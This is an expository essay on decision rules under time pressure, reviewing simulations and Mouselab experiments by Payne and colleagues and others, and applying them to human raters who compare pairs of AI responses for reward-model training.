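# Time pressure and simplified decision rules in comparing options, from laboratory choices to ratings of AI responses

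## Decision rules for comparing options, and what a time limit can change

Multi-attribute choice is choice between options that differ in several respects, which psychologists call attributes. Someone looking for an apartment has to weigh the rent against the noise and the distance from work, and someone choosing between two gambles has to weigh the possible gains and losses and how likely each is. One option is seldom best on every attribute, so people need a way to turn several comparisons into one decision. Since the 1950s, researchers have described a number of these methods, called decision rules, and have also studied how time pressure affects their use.

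Much of this work comes from the American researchers John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson. In *The Adaptive Decision Maker* (1993), they argue that people choose a rule by balancing effort against accuracy. A thorough rule tends to find the better option, but it takes more work, and a person on a tight deadline may not be able to finish it.

People who rate AI responses face a choice of this sort. In a pairwise comparison the rater sees one prompt, such as a question or a request for code, together with two responses to it, and picks the better one. The responses may differ in correctness, completeness, length, layout and tone. Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r. A common training method adjusts the network until the gap between two responses' numbers predicts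 the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The developers then train the AI system to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model learns only which response raters chose, not why. If raters often pick the better-looking response, a better appearance will tend to raise a response's score.

One worry is that raters in a hurry may rely on surface cues, which are features a person can take in without close reading, such as length, formatting and confident tone. No known experiment has randomly assigned deadlines to people rating AI responses and measured how much these cues then affect their ratings. The most closely related theory is about decision rules, and its predictions need careful interpretation.

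### Six rules and one pair of responses

Take an invented case. A rater cares about three attributes and gives each a weight, which says how much it should count. The two responses get these scores out of ten:

| Attribute | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Presentation | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The weighted additive rule uses all the scores and weights in the table. The rater multiplies each score by its weight, adds the products, and chooses the response with the highest total. Response A gets 45 + 15 + 8 = 68 and response B gets 25 + 21 + 16 = 62, so the rater picks A. The rule is compensatory, meaning that a good value on one attribute can make up for a bad value on another. Here B loses 20 points to A on correctness but gains back only 6 on completeness and 8 on presentation. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision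 Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) uses this rule as its standard for accuracy and measures the simpler rules against it.

The equal-weight rule ignores the weights and adds the raw scores, which gives A 18 and B 20, so the choice switches from A to B. The rater still looks at every score, but A's four-point lead on correctness now counts the same as B's four-point lead on presentation, and B wins because it also leads on completeness. Payne and colleagues cite work from the 1970s that recommended equal weights as a highly accurate simplification in some settings. Little is lost when the attributes matter about equally.

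Tallying, called "majority of confirming dimensions" in the 1986 work, discards more information. The rater counts the attributes on which each response wins and picks the one with more wins, here B by two to one. The size of a win doesn't matter, so the rater would still pick B if its correctness score were zero.

Under the lexicographic rule, the rater picks the option that is best on the most important attribute and considers the next attribute only to break a tie. Correctness has the largest weight, and A leads on it by 9 to 5, so the rater picks A. Researchers who study inferences, such as judging which of two cities is larger, call the same procedure take-the-best.

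A variant, the lexicographic semiorder, treats small differences as ties, which can make preferences circular. Suppose three other responses are equally complete and score 9, 8 and 7 on correctness and 3, 5 and 7 on presentation. A rater who ignores one-point differences in correctness prefers the second response to the first and the third to the second, both times because of presentation. The same rater prefers the first to the third, because their correctness scores differ by two points. A reward model gives each response a single score, so it cannot reproduce all three preferences.

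Elimination by aspects, which the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1972, also starts with the most important attribute, but the rater drops every option that scores below a cutoff on it, then does the same with the next attribute until one option is left. With a cutoff of 6, the rater drops response B for its 5 on correctness, and A wins. With a cutoff of 5, both responses pass on correctness and completeness, but the rater drops A for its 4 on presentation, and B wins. The rule can therefore select either response, depending on the cutoff.

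Satisficing, an idea from Herbert Simon's work in the 1950s, means considering options one at a time and accepting the first that passes a cutoff on every attribute, without looking at the rest. If all the cutoffs are 5, A fails on presentation and B passes. If they are all 4, both pass, so the rater chooses whichever response they read first. If they are all 6, neither passes, and in the version that Payne and colleagues programmed, the choice is then random.

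People can also combine rules. A shopper facing eight products might use elimination by aspects to narrow them to three, then compare those with the weighted additive rule. Payne and colleagues included a combination of this kind because people had used it in earlier studies. It is of little use to a rater with two responses, though, because the list is already short and the combination becomes the weighted additive rule from the start.

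### A simple rule need not be a superficial one

A rater who glances at the layout of the two responses and picks the tidier one also chooses B, like the raters who use equal weights or a tally. Those two raters judged both responses for correctness and completeness, but the one who looked at layout may not have read either response. A single choice is therefore very weak evidence of how the rater made it, so researchers either record what people look at or design sets of choices for which the rules lead to different answers.

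The lexicographic rater ignored two of the three attributes and still reached the same answer as the weighted additive rule. Whether a rule goes wrong depends more on which information it uses than on how much it ignores. The lexicographic rule starts with the most important attribute. The worry is that raters start with the most visible one, and nothing in the definitions above makes these the same attribute.

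A simple decision rule is less likely to save time in rating AI responses than in the laboratory. In the typical experiment, people see a table of values or uncover the values one by one on a screen, and the number for the most important attribute takes no longer to read than any other. The lexicographic rule, which picks the option that is best on the most important attribute, therefore takes very little effort. Researchers who count effort in elementary information processes (single mental steps such as reading or comparing two values) give it a low effort score. A rater of AI responses has no such table and has to work out the values. Judging presentation takes a second or two, but judging correctness may mean redoing a calculation, running code or looking up a source. So picking the more correct response could easily take most of the time needed to weigh all the attributes.

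The older findings are hard to apply to raters of AI responses. Suppose an experiment shows that people under time pressure switch to a lexicographic rule, which compares options on the most important attribute first. If raters did the same and considered correctness most important, they would judge on correctness and ignore layout, which would be a fairly good result. The switch would be worrying only if the difficulty of judging correctness pushed raters to some other attribute instead. That is plausible, but it needs separate evidence.

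A rater could also care only about correctness and still go by appearance. Hong and Levent, in *JDM Under Pressure*, an overview of research on judgment and decision making, describe how shoppers short of time use brand name and price as stand-ins for qualities they haven't checked. A rater might likewise treat neat formatting or an assured tone as a sign that the writer knew the subject. The rater might then guess that B's correctness is 8 and A's is 4, apply the lexicographic rule correctly to those guesses, and pick B. How much harm this does depends on how well formatting tracks correctness in the responses being rated. The guess is a decent one where polished responses are usually more accurate.

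The rules also differ in the order in which a person examines the information, which matters under time pressure. Someone using the weighted additive rule, the equal-weight rule or satisficing can finish with option A before starting on B. Someone using the lexicographic rule or elimination by aspects goes attribute by attribute across all the options. Payne and colleagues call the first approach alternative-based processing and the second attribute-based processing. Prose more or less forces readers into alternative-based processing, because a rater comparing two long answers on completeness alone still has to go through both.

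### Working faster, reading less and changing the rule

People who have too little time to decide as they usually do can respond in at least three ways. They can process the same information faster (acceleration), process only part of it, usually the part that seems most important (filtration), or change the decision rule itself (a strategy shift).

The first two ideas go back to James G. Miller, who wrote in 1960 about how living things cope with information overload, when information arrives faster than they can handle it. His list also included a way of giving up, which later writers on decisions call avoidance. In a choice task, the extreme form would be to pick at random. Peter Wright extended this work to decision making in 1974. He treated a shortage of time as another thing that makes a task complex, and argued that people would respond by simplifying.

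*The effect of time pressure on risky choice behavior* (Ben Zur and Breznitz, 1981) was an early study of what people look at while choosing under time pressure. Its 36 participants chose between two gambles at a time, with 8, 16 or 32 seconds for each choice, and could call up the amounts and probabilities in any order. With 8 seconds, they spent more of their time on the amounts they could lose and the probabilities of losing, whereas with 32 seconds they preferred to look at the winning side. They also chose less risky gambles when they had only 8 seconds, and what they looked at was related to what they chose. According to Payne and colleagues, they spent less time on each item as well, so filtration occurred together with some acceleration. The two gambles in each pair had the same expected value, so the hurried choices were not worse on that measure.

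In the A and B example, the three responses to pressure can have different consequences. Acceleration alone changes nothing as long as the rater's judgments stay accurate, and A still wins 68 to 62. But a rater who reads faster may miss an error. If the rater then gives B a 7 for correctness instead of the 5 it deserved, B's total rises to 72 and B wins, even though the rule and the weights haven't changed.

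With filtration, the result depends on which attributes the rater drops. A rater who drops presentation and keeps the two weightier attributes has A ahead by 60 to 46. If the rater instead drops correctness because it is slow to judge, B leads by 37 to 23. Filtration can also be partial, changing how much an attribute counts without removing it. If correctness and completeness keep their weights of 5 and 3 while the weight of presentation rises from 2, the two responses tie when it reaches 3.5, and B wins above that. A rater could therefore favor B while still reading everything and adding up weighted scores.

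The usual claim is that people under time pressure filter information by importance. Payne and colleagues cite several studies, including Wright's, in which the most important information gained weight under time pressure. In *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, Maule and Summers (2016) note that Wright found people concentrating on negative information and that others replicated his result, but that a 1990 experiment by Svenson, Edland and Slovic found a tilt towards positive information. They reconcile these findings by saying that negative information mattered more in some of the tasks and positive information in others. That may well be right, but it explains the results only if somebody measures importance separately from what hurried people look at. Otherwise whatever they look at will count as important, and a rater who focuses on an AI response's bullet points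 would also count as filtering by importance.

It can be hard to tell filtration from a strategy shift. A rater who sets out to weigh all three attributes but runs out of patience after correctness makes the same choice from the same information as a rater who adopted the lexicographic rule from the start. Maule and Summers deal with this by treating a switch of rule, usually from a compensatory rule to a simpler one, as a large-scale change, and filtration and acceleration as small-scale changes in processing. They found no research on how the two levels relate. They side with a later view of Payne, Bettman and Mary Frances Luce that people often build a decision from small mental steps as they go, rather than selecting a complete rule and then carrying it out. If so, there will sometimes be no sharp answer to the question of which rule a hurried person used.

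People probably respond to time pressure in more than three ways. Maule and Summers mention experiments in which a small group of participants accounted for every missed deadline, as if they had decided to ignore the time limit, and others in which time pressure sent people back to habit. They also cite evidence that people who filter more tend to accelerate less, which suggests that individuals lean towards one or the other. When they surveyed 220 experienced professionals, most of them managers, about a recent decision under time pressure, they found six distinct ways of adapting. These are recollections, and people may not know how they decided. Habit may still matter for raters, who make the same kind of judgment repeatedly and so have many chances to form one.

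### Deadlines and the cost of delay

Time pressure comes in two forms. Under a deadline, a person has a fixed amount of time and faces no penalty for using all of it, but time may run out before the decision is finished. A rater who evaluates one response at a time and is cut off after the first knows that A scores 68 overall but knows nothing about B. A rater who started by comparing the two on correctness would at least know their scores on that attribute, 9 and 5. Payne and colleagues give this as a reason to expect attribute-based rules to hold up better as time limits tighten.

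In the other form, opportunity-cost time pressure, there is no deadline, but every second spent lowers the payoff. The person has to decide when to stop, and may stop too soon or too late. *When time is money* (Payne, Bettman and Luce, 1996) examined this kind of pressure with simulations and two experiments. Participants mostly adapted well, but those whose goal was to be accurate ended up with a lower expected payoff than those whose goal was to save effort, presumably because they kept deliberating as the payoff fell.

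Piecework creates pressure of this second form. A rater paid one dollar per comparison would earn thirty dollars an hour at two minutes each, but only twelve at five minutes each. No timer appears on the screen, and the rater may feel free to take as long as the task needs, but reading carefully lowers the hourly earnings. Piecework differs from the experiments, where one payoff reflected both the quality of the choice and the time it took. A pieceworker whose answers nobody checks loses money by working slowly but not by making mistakes, so the pressure to work fast could be stronger than anything in the 1996 results.

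Rieskamp and Hoffrage (2008), in *Inferences under time pressure*, directly compared two forms of time pressure. People searched for information on a computerized board and then made inferences, with either a time limit on each choice or a cost for being slow. Under high pressure of either form, the lexicographic rule predicted their inferences best, while under low pressure a weighted rule that used all the information did better. This gives some support for applying findings about deadlines to people who have no deadline but use up their own time by being slow. The experiments don't show which attribute people would turn to if they had two pages of prose instead of a board.

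## Computer simulations of decision rules under a time limit

Switching to a simpler rule under time pressure makes sense only if the rule saves a lot of work and loses little accuracy. In the early 1980s, researchers had no agreed measure of either. Eric Johnson and John Payne proposed a measure of each in *Effort and Accuracy in Choice* (1985), in which a computer program applied six rules to randomly generated gambles. In 1986, Payne and colleagues extended the method to ten rules and limited how long each rule could run.

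These simulations show how well a person would do if they followed a given rule without mistakes and had to stop after a certain number of mental steps. No people took part, but researchers can compare the results with how people actually behave, as the same 1986 work later does.

### Counting mental steps

The measure of effort builds on Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's idea that researchers can break thinking into elementary information processes and count them. Johnson and Payne's list for decision rules has eight: reading a value, comparing two values, finding the difference between them, adding, multiplying a value by its weight, eliminating an option, moving to the next item, and announcing the choice. The effort a rule takes on a particular problem is the total number of these steps.

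Responses A and B from the earlier example can be used to count the steps in the weighted additive rule. A scored 9 on correctness, 5 on completeness and 4 on presentation, B scored 5, 7 and 8, and the weights were 5, 3 and 2. For each of A's attributes, the rater reads the weight, reads the score and multiplies the two. The three attributes take six readings and three multiplications, and summing the products takes two additions. Response B takes the same number of steps. The rater then compares the totals, 68 and 62, and chooses A. The whole process takes 12 readings, 6 multiplications, 4 additions and 1 comparison, or 23 steps.

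Under the lexicographic rule, the rater first finds the most important attribute by reading three weights and making two comparisons. The rater then reads the two correctness scores, compares them and eliminates B. This takes 9 steps in total (5 readings, 3 comparisons and 1 elimination).

These counts follow the conventions of *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (Bettman, Johnson and Payne, 1988), which leaves out the moves because every reading in its experiment came with one. The paper works through a similar case with four job candidates and three attributes, where the weighted additive rule takes 47 steps, about twice as many as for A and B. The lexicographic rule would take about 15. The absolute gap therefore grows quickly as options are added, since the weighted additive rule requires reading everything about each new option, while the lexicographic rule requires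 reading only one score.

### Testing the counts on people

A count of steps is useful only if it corresponds to something people experience, such as time or strain. Bettman and colleagues tested whether it does with seven adults, who each came in for eight sessions. After a training session, the participants applied a different prescribed rule to 20 problems in each of six sessions. Each problem was a choice among two to six job candidates rated on two to four qualities, such as leadership and creativity. The ratings were hidden in boxes on a computer screen, and a box opened when the participant moved the mouse onto it. If someone went to a box out of order, it stayed shut and the computer buzzed, so the researchers could be fairly sure that people were following the rule. After each choice, the participants rated its difficulty and the effort they had put in.

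Decision times fitted the theory well. On problems the size of A and B, the weighted additive rule took an average of 24.6 seconds and the lexicographic rule 12.5. With six candidates and four attributes, the averages were 154.5 and 46.7 seconds. When Bettman and colleagues counted the steps and let each kind have its own duration, their model explained 84% of the variation in decision times, compared with 75% using the number of readings alone. They estimated about 1.2 seconds for a reading, including the mouse movement, 0.8 for an addition and 2.2 for a multiplication. Each kind of step took about the same time whichever rule it belonged to, as expected if the rules are built from the same basic steps. The estimates for comparisons (under 0.1 seconds) and eliminations (1.8) are less reliable because the two tended to occur together, which made their effects hard to separate.

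The 1986 simulation uses a simple count that gives every step the same weight. A count of this kind explained 75% of the variation in times, no more than a count of readings alone.

The evidence on felt effort is weaker still. A model that weighted each kind of step separately explained 59% of the variation in effort ratings, compared with 56% for a model that used only readings and 57% for one that used only the name of the rule and the size of the problem. Time and felt effort correlated at only .29, so a rule can be slow without feeling hard, and a person who avoids a rule because it feels hard may not save much time.

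Unlike the simulated rules, which never make mistakes, people also made errors on about 12% of trials, mostly by picking the wrong candidate. Elimination by aspects, supposedly one of the easy rules, accounted for nearly a third of these errors, more than the weighted additive rule.

The researchers supplied every weight and rating as a one-digit number, and Bettman and colleagues acknowledge that this removed the possibly difficult work of deciding how good an option is on each attribute.

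### Ten rules and 288 conditions

Payne and colleagues programmed ten decision rules. Seven were the weighted additive rule, the equal-weight rule, tallying, the lexicographic rule, the lexicographic semiorder, elimination by aspects and satisficing. Two combined rules used elimination by aspects to cut the options to three or fewer, then applied either the weighted additive rule or tallying. The tenth rule picked at random.

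The problems had 2, 5 or 8 options and 2, 5 or 8 attributes, with scores drawn at random between 0 and 1,000. The weights were either fairly even or very uneven. In similar problems that the researchers gave to people, one even set of weights was .22, .26, .24 and .28, and one uneven set gave .86 to the top attribute and split the remaining .14 among the other three. Half of the conditions allowed dominated options, which are no better than some other option on any attribute and worse on at least one, and half excluded them. The programs could run to the end or had to stop after 150, 100 or 50 steps. With two settings for the cutoffs, this made 288 conditions, and the researchers ran each rule on 200 problems in each condition.

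The researchers designed the weighted additive, equal-weight and tallying programs to take the best option found so far when the steps ran out. They had the lexicographic, elimination and satisficing programs pick at random among the options not yet ruled out.

To score the choices, Payne and colleagues used relative accuracy:

Relative accuracy = (V_chosen − V_random) / (V_best − V_random)

V is an option's total under the weighted additive rule, V_best is the highest total, and V_random is the average total from a random pick. With A at 68 and B at 62, V_random is 65. Choosing A scores (68 − 65) / (68 − 65) = 1, and choosing B scores (62 − 65) / (68 − 65) = −1. A rule that picked the better of two such responses three times out of four would average .50. The measure makes the weighted additive rule correct by definition, so it only shows how close other rules come to it.

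Averaging the published results over the four kinds of problem (even or uneven weights, with or without dominated options) gives these figures:

| Rule | Steps to finish | No limit | 150 steps | 100 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted additive | 160 | 1.00 | .91 | .80 | .23 |
| Lexicographic | 60 | .79 | .80 | .79 | .54 |
| Lexicographic semiorder | 79 | .75 | .74 | .71 | .46 |
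| Elimination by aspects | 85 | .61 | .69 | .67 | .56 |
| Elimination, then weighted additive | 104 | .75 | .80 | .75 | .40 |
| Equal-weight | 85 | .56 | .55 | .52 | .43 |
| Elimination, then tallying | 88 | .47 | .54 | .50 | .39 |
| Tallying | 144 | .32 | .27 | .22 | .10 |
| Satisficing | 55 | .18 | .20 | .19 | .16 |

Results varied widely between kinds of problem, which the averages don't show. With uneven weights and no time limit, the lexicographic rule reached 90% of the weighted additive rule's accuracy with just under 40% of the effort, since an attribute with most of the weight will usually decide the total on its own. With even weights and dominated options present, the equal-weight rule did best among the simple rules, at .89, and the lexicographic rule managed .69. When the weights became uneven, the equal-weight rule dropped to .67. No simple rule did well on every kind of problem,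 so a person who wants to save effort without losing much accuracy has to change rules as the problems change.

Some rules did much worse when dominated options, those worse all round than another option, were removed. With even weights, the equal-weight rule fell from .89 to .41 and tallying from .62 to .07. The lexicographic rule hardly changed, going from .69 to .67. Without dominated options, an option that is strong on one attribute tends to be weak on another, so the choice depends on trade-offs. With two options and two attributes, each option wins on one, so a tally always ends in a tie. Responses A and B are a problem of this harder kind, since A wins on correctness and B wins on the other two attributes.

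The time limits reversed much of the ranking. The weighted additive rule still scored .80 with 100 steps but fell to .23 with 50. Elimination by aspects lost only about .05, from an average of .61 with no limit to .56 with the tightest one. Payne and colleagues give its score without time pressure as .69, but that matches the average in their results for the loosest limit, 150 steps. It isn't obvious why a loose limit should help the rule.

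Payne and colleagues report that elimination by aspects was the most accurate rule for three of the four kinds of problem under the tightest limit. Its leads over the lexicographic rule in those three were .06, .01 and zero, and the scores have a standard error of about .03, so it would be safer to call the two rules about equally good. In *When time is money*, where delay lowers the payoff and there is no deadline, the simulation also favored the lexicographic rule.

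Elimination by aspects had done far worse in Johnson and Payne's 1985 simulation, with an accuracy of about 30%. That version ignored the importance of the attributes when it searched, whereas the 1986 version started with the most important one. Payne and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to this change, although the gambles also differed between the two studies. A rater who eliminates responses by their layout before looking at anything else would be closer to the 1985 version. The simulations give no reason to expect good results from a simple rule that starts with an unimportant attribute.

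### Why a quick look at every option survives the cutoff

With eight options and eight attributes, the weighted additive rule takes 400 steps, or about 50 for each option. If the limit is 50 steps, the program has scored only about one option when time runs out. It chooses that option because it has no other to compare it with, so the choice is little better than random. With a limit of 100 steps, the program can choose the better of two options, but without scoring the other six.

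Elimination by aspects first finds the most important attribute and then checks every option on it. The cutoff was 500 on a scale from 0 to 1,000, so about half of the options fail this first check. If the program runs out of time at that point, it picks at random among the remaining options, which all score reasonably well on the most important attribute. Under such a time limit, a little information about every option is more useful than complete information about one.

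The equal-weight rule is an exception. It also works through one option at a time, but it ignores the weights and needs about half as many steps, so it can evaluate about twice as many options before the cutoff. With even weights and dominated options present, it scored .72 under the tightest limit, compared with .49 for the next best rule, elimination by aspects.

Part of the weighted additive rule's collapse under a time limit comes from how the researchers programmed it to stop. If it had evaluated only one option when time ran out, it chose that option, however poor. A person could choose an unread option instead when the evaluated one was poor, and would do better on average than the program without otherwise changing the rule.

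The collapse also comes mostly from large problems. With two options and two attributes, the weighted additive rule takes 28 steps in the simulation, including moves. Comparing A and B on their three attributes would take around 40 steps, by rough interpolation, and the program would finish within even the tightest limit. A pairwise comparison of AI responses is a small problem when measured in mental steps, and a rater would not need to simplify it. If raters run out of time, it is probably because some of the steps are slow.

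### Learning which rule to use

The simulations show which rule would be best for a problem, but a person can't run 200 trials before each choice. Working out the costs and benefits of every rule in advance could easily take longer than just using the most thorough one. Lieder and Griffiths, in *Strategy Selection as Rational Metareasoning* (2017), offer an account of how people might get round this. They suggest that people learn from experience to predict how each rule will perform, using features of the problem that are easy to see, and then pick the rule with the highest predicted value:

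Value of a rule = expected payoff − (cost of a second × expected number of seconds)

One model of gambling choices simulates a person who predicts each rule's payoff and duration from weighted sums of features such as the number of options, the highest probability and the spread of the payoffs. The simulated person adjusts the weights after seeing how each choice turned out. They also occasionally try rules whose prospects are uncertain, since otherwise they might never discover that an unfamiliar rule works better.

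Lieder and Griffiths trained the model on random gambles and tested it on the kinds of problem Payne and colleagues had given people. Time pressure raised its use of the lexicographic rule and elimination by aspects by about 30 percentage points, and uneven probabilities raised it by about 44. People had changed in the same direction in both cases. A rival model, in which people learn associations between strategies and broad types of problem, predicted no change. These results support the account, but the simulation uses the same ten rules and allows one second for every step, so it does not independently support the step counts.

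In *When to use which heuristic* (2015), Lieder and Griffiths tested whether people learn which decision rule suits a problem. They had 120 people play bankers deciding which of two companies should get a loan. The lexicographic rule and the weighted additive rule disagreed on every pair, and each was right on half of them, so anyone who stuck to one rule would have scored 50%. The participants scored 64.6%. They didn't measurably improve over the 30 choices, which suggests that they arrived with some skill at matching rules to problems. Lieder and Griffiths concede that people may instead have used a single, more complicated rule.

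In one of the 2017 experiments, 100 people had four minutes per block to win as many points as they could from a stream of gambles, and studying a gamble was rarely worth the time. From the first block to the last, the share of gambles on which they looked at any payoffs fell from 37% to 19%, while their points per second rose. In another experiment, people could win points only from small gambles, and they learned to look at more information, from about 5.0 items per gamble to 6.4. So people can learn to put in more effort as well as less, at least when they can see from the payoffs whether the effort was worthwhile.

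Under this formula, careful work may not be worth the extra time for a paid rater. Suppose the earlier pieceworker, who earns one dollar per comparison, can use a careful method that takes five minutes or a quick one that takes two. Even if the rater loses the dollar for a wrong answer and values time at only $12 an hour, the three extra minutes cost 60 cents, so the careful method would have to raise the chance of payment by 60 percentage points to be worth it. Real raters may also care about doing the job properly, which would count as part of the payoff. But they see how long each comparison took and may seldom find out whether they were right, so they may learn mostly about speed. This is a deduction from the theory, and none of these experiments involved rating AI responses.

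### When some attributes take longer to read

Payne and colleagues' 1986 simulation assumes that every step takes a similar amount of time, which they call "clearly an oversimplification". The 1988 estimates show that this is wrong for arithmetic, since a multiplication took more than twice as long as an addition. For raters, the more important part of the assumption is that every item takes equally long to read. The 1988 experiment could not have revealed a problem with that part, because a one-digit rating for leadership takes no longer to read than one for creativity.

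Responses A and B can illustrate what happens without that assumption. Suppose a rater needs 4 seconds to compare them on presentation, 60 seconds on completeness and 180 seconds on correctness (these times are invented). The rater knows the times in advance, chooses the attributes that cover as much of the total weight as the limit allows, and adds up the weighted scores for those attributes.

| Time limit | Attributes that fit | Time used | A | B | Choice |
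|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Presentation | 4 seconds | 8 | 16 | B |
| 70 seconds | Presentation and completeness | 64 seconds | 23 | 37 | B |
| 200 seconds | Correctness and presentation | 184 seconds | 53 | 41 | A |
| 250 seconds | All three | 244 seconds | 68 | 62 | A |

The rater's choice changes from B to A between 70 and 200 seconds. With these numbers, it has changed by 184 seconds, when correctness and presentation first fit within the time limit together. At 180 seconds correctness fits on its own, but it carries no more weight than presentation and completeness combined. The rater's judgments and weights are the same at every limit, with correctness always counting for half of the total weight, but under the shorter limits the rater has no time to use it.

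If the same 244 seconds were split evenly, each attribute would take about 81 seconds, so a rater with 100 seconds could compare the responses on only one attribute. The rater would sensibly pick correctness and choose A, instead of B as with the unequal times.

A rater who tried to cover the most weight per second would begin with presentation, which has a weight of 2 and takes 4 seconds. Completeness has a tenth as much weight per second, and correctness has even less. This order is the exact reverse of the order of importance, even though the rater is trading effort against accuracy in a reasonable way. It also leads the rater to keep picking B at longer time limits. With a limit of 200 seconds, the rater has 136 seconds left after presentation and completeness, which is too few for correctness. The rater needs the full 244 seconds to pick A.

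If an unfinished check is worthless, a rater who insists on checking correctness first does no better under a 70-second limit, because the rater would have to guess and would pick A half the time. In practice, a partial check may well turn up something, since an obvious error in the first paragraph takes only a few seconds to find. The invented times are based on an all-or-nothing check of correctness, which fits a calculation that the rater has to redo from start to finish much better than an essay with several independent claims.

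## Experiments that record what people look at before a deadline

In the simulation, the rules that involve a quick look at every option performed best when the number of steps was tightly limited. People who adapt well to a tight deadline should therefore search more by attribute. Payne and colleagues tested this in two experiments, reported with the simulation in 1986, by recording what people looked at before choosing.

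### Boxes that open under the cursor

The recordings came from Mouselab, a program that hides a table's values in boxes, like those in the experiment with job candidates. A box stays open only while the cursor is in it, so people see one value at a time. The program logs which boxes they open, in what order and for how long.

The table in these experiments had 20 boxes. Four held the probabilities of four possible outcomes, and the other 16 held the amounts that each of four gambles would pay under each outcome. The same probabilities applied to all four gambles, so an outcome works like an attribute and its probability like that attribute's weight. On trials with a time limit, a clock in the corner of the screen slowly disappeared. Once it was gone, the computer beeped, the boxes stopped opening and the participant had to choose.

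The number of boxes opened and the time spent on each are easy to calculate. To describe the order of search, researchers mostly use an index that Payne introduced in 1976. Perkovic, Bown and Kaptan (2018) say that his paper is the main reason search patterns have received more attention than any other measure of this kind.

Search index = (option moves − attribute moves) / (option moves + attribute moves)

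An option move goes to a different attribute of the same option, and an attribute move goes to the same attribute of a different option. The index runs from +1 for someone who searches purely by option to −1 for someone who searches purely by attribute. It excludes moves that change both the option and the attribute and moves that return to the same value.

Suppose the scores of responses A and B, from the earlier example, were hidden in boxes like these. A rater who opens A's three scores and then B's three makes four option moves and one diagonal jump, so the index is (4 − 0) / 4 = 1. Another rater compares the two responses on correctness, then completeness, then presentation, always opening A first. That makes three attribute moves and two diagonal jumps, for an index of −1. If this second rater saves mouse movement by starting each new attribute with the response they looked at last,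 the two jumps become option moves and the index rises to (2 − 3) / 5 = −.20, even though the rater has made the same comparisons.

Payne and colleagues calculated that moving between boxes could take less than a tenth of a second, and thought Mouselab came close to recording eye movements. But when researchers later compared it with an eye tracker, using choices among apartments and gambles, people using Mouselab needed more time to get the information, tended to search more systematically, and made different choices. Mouselab may therefore make people look more methodical than they would be with an open table, and may make a 15-second limit more restrictive.

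### Four gambles in 15 or 25 seconds

In the first experiment, 16 students at Duke University each made 40 choices. They saw 20 sets of gambles twice in random order, once with no time limit and once with 15 seconds. That limit was severe, since people in pilot tests had taken about 50 seconds without one. The probabilities were fairly even in half of the sets and very uneven in the rest. At the end, the researchers picked one choice at random and played it for real, with up to $9.99 to win.

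The second experiment was the same except that it had ten students and a 25-second limit. The averages for both experiments are below. Those for the index, accuracy and the share of time spent on probabilities in the second experiment are means of the published results for each condition.

| Measure | No limit (16 students) | 15 seconds | No limit (10 students) | 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
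| Boxes opened | 35.0 | 16.7 | 37.3 | 23.2 |
| Total seconds looking | 25.7 | 8.1 | 26.2 | 12.8 |
| Seconds per opening | .67 | .49 | .65 | .56 |
| Share of time on the likeliest outcome | .37 | .40 | .31 | .33 |
| Share of time on probabilities | .25 | .29 | .24 | .24 |
| Search index | −.22 | −.28 | .00 | .00 |
| Relative accuracy | .62 | .48 | .49 | .45 |

People sped up under time pressure, spending about a quarter less time on each value under the 15-second limit and about a seventh less under the 25-second limit. Both differences are very unlikely to be due to chance. But the speed-up didn't come close to making up for the lost time. Under the 15-second limit, people spent 8.1 seconds looking at values. At the pace they kept without a limit, .67 seconds per box, they would have opened about 12 boxes in that time. They opened 16.7, which was still less than half as many as they opened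 without a limit.

Some of the apparent acceleration could be a change of rule rather than the same thinking done faster. A box stays open while a person thinks about what is in it, so someone who stopped multiplying payoffs by probabilities would also spend less time on each box. Bettman and colleagues later estimated that one multiplication takes 2.2 seconds. Even without a time limit, people in the first experiment took about .71 seconds per opening when the probabilities were fairly even and .64 when they were very uneven, which hints that time per value depends partly on what people do with the value.

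Filtration has reasonable support too. With a 15-second limit, people opened fewer boxes than there were on the screen, even counting repeat visits, so in a typical choice they left at least three values unseen. They also spent a larger share of their time on the most likely outcome and on the probabilities. These changes were small. The lexicographic rule needs only eight boxes here, the four probabilities and then each gamble's payoff for the most likely outcome. People with 15 seconds opened about twice that many on average, though some may have used the rule on some trials.

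Ben Zur and Breznitz had found the same combination of filtration and some acceleration in *The effect of time pressure on risky choice behavior*. Payne and colleagues report that Ben Zur and Breznitz considered it the best way to handle too much information before a deadline. Their experiment could not really show this, because the gambles in each pair were equally good on average, so participants had no better option to miss.

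Ben Zur and Breznitz's other finding, that hurried people choose safer gambles, doesn't seem to be general. Olschewski and Rieskamp (2021) had people choose repeatedly between two gambles, with or without high time pressure, and found that people under pressure made more risky choices and were less consistent. Inconsistency alone could shift choices in either direction. If some choices become random, someone who usually takes the safe gamble will take more risks, and someone who usually takes the risky one will take fewer. Inconsistency can't fully explain Ben Zur and Breznitz's result, because their participants also changed what they looked at.

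### How much the search index shows

The evidence for a strategy shift is much weaker. Under the 15-second limit, the index moved from −.22 to −.28, so attribute moves rose from about 61% to about 64% of the moves it counts. This change just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p < .059). The tests also treated the 640 choices as the units of analysis instead of the 16 students. That hardly matters for a result as large as the one for speed, but a borderline result could easily disappear if students reacted to the limit differently.

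Payne and colleagues also found that people divided their time among the attributes more unevenly under the 15-second limit (p < .05), which is a second sign of a shift. Simple rules such as elimination by aspects should have this effect, but so should filtration, and we can't distinguish the two with this measure. Rieskamp and Hoffrage's study of inferences also found that people under time pressure looked at less and searched more by attribute, so the direction of the change is probably right. But the three-point change in the share of moves is not very clear, although Payne and colleagues describe their experiment as the first to show "clear changes" of strategy under time pressure.

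The probabilities had a far larger effect than the deadline. When they were very uneven, the index fell from −.12 to −.37 in the first experiment and from .12 to −.13 in the second. This is better evidence that people adapt than the effect of the deadline, because a 15-second limit may force people to search less thoroughly, while uneven probabilities don't force them to search differently. People apparently noticed that one outcome mattered much more than the others and changed their search accordingly.

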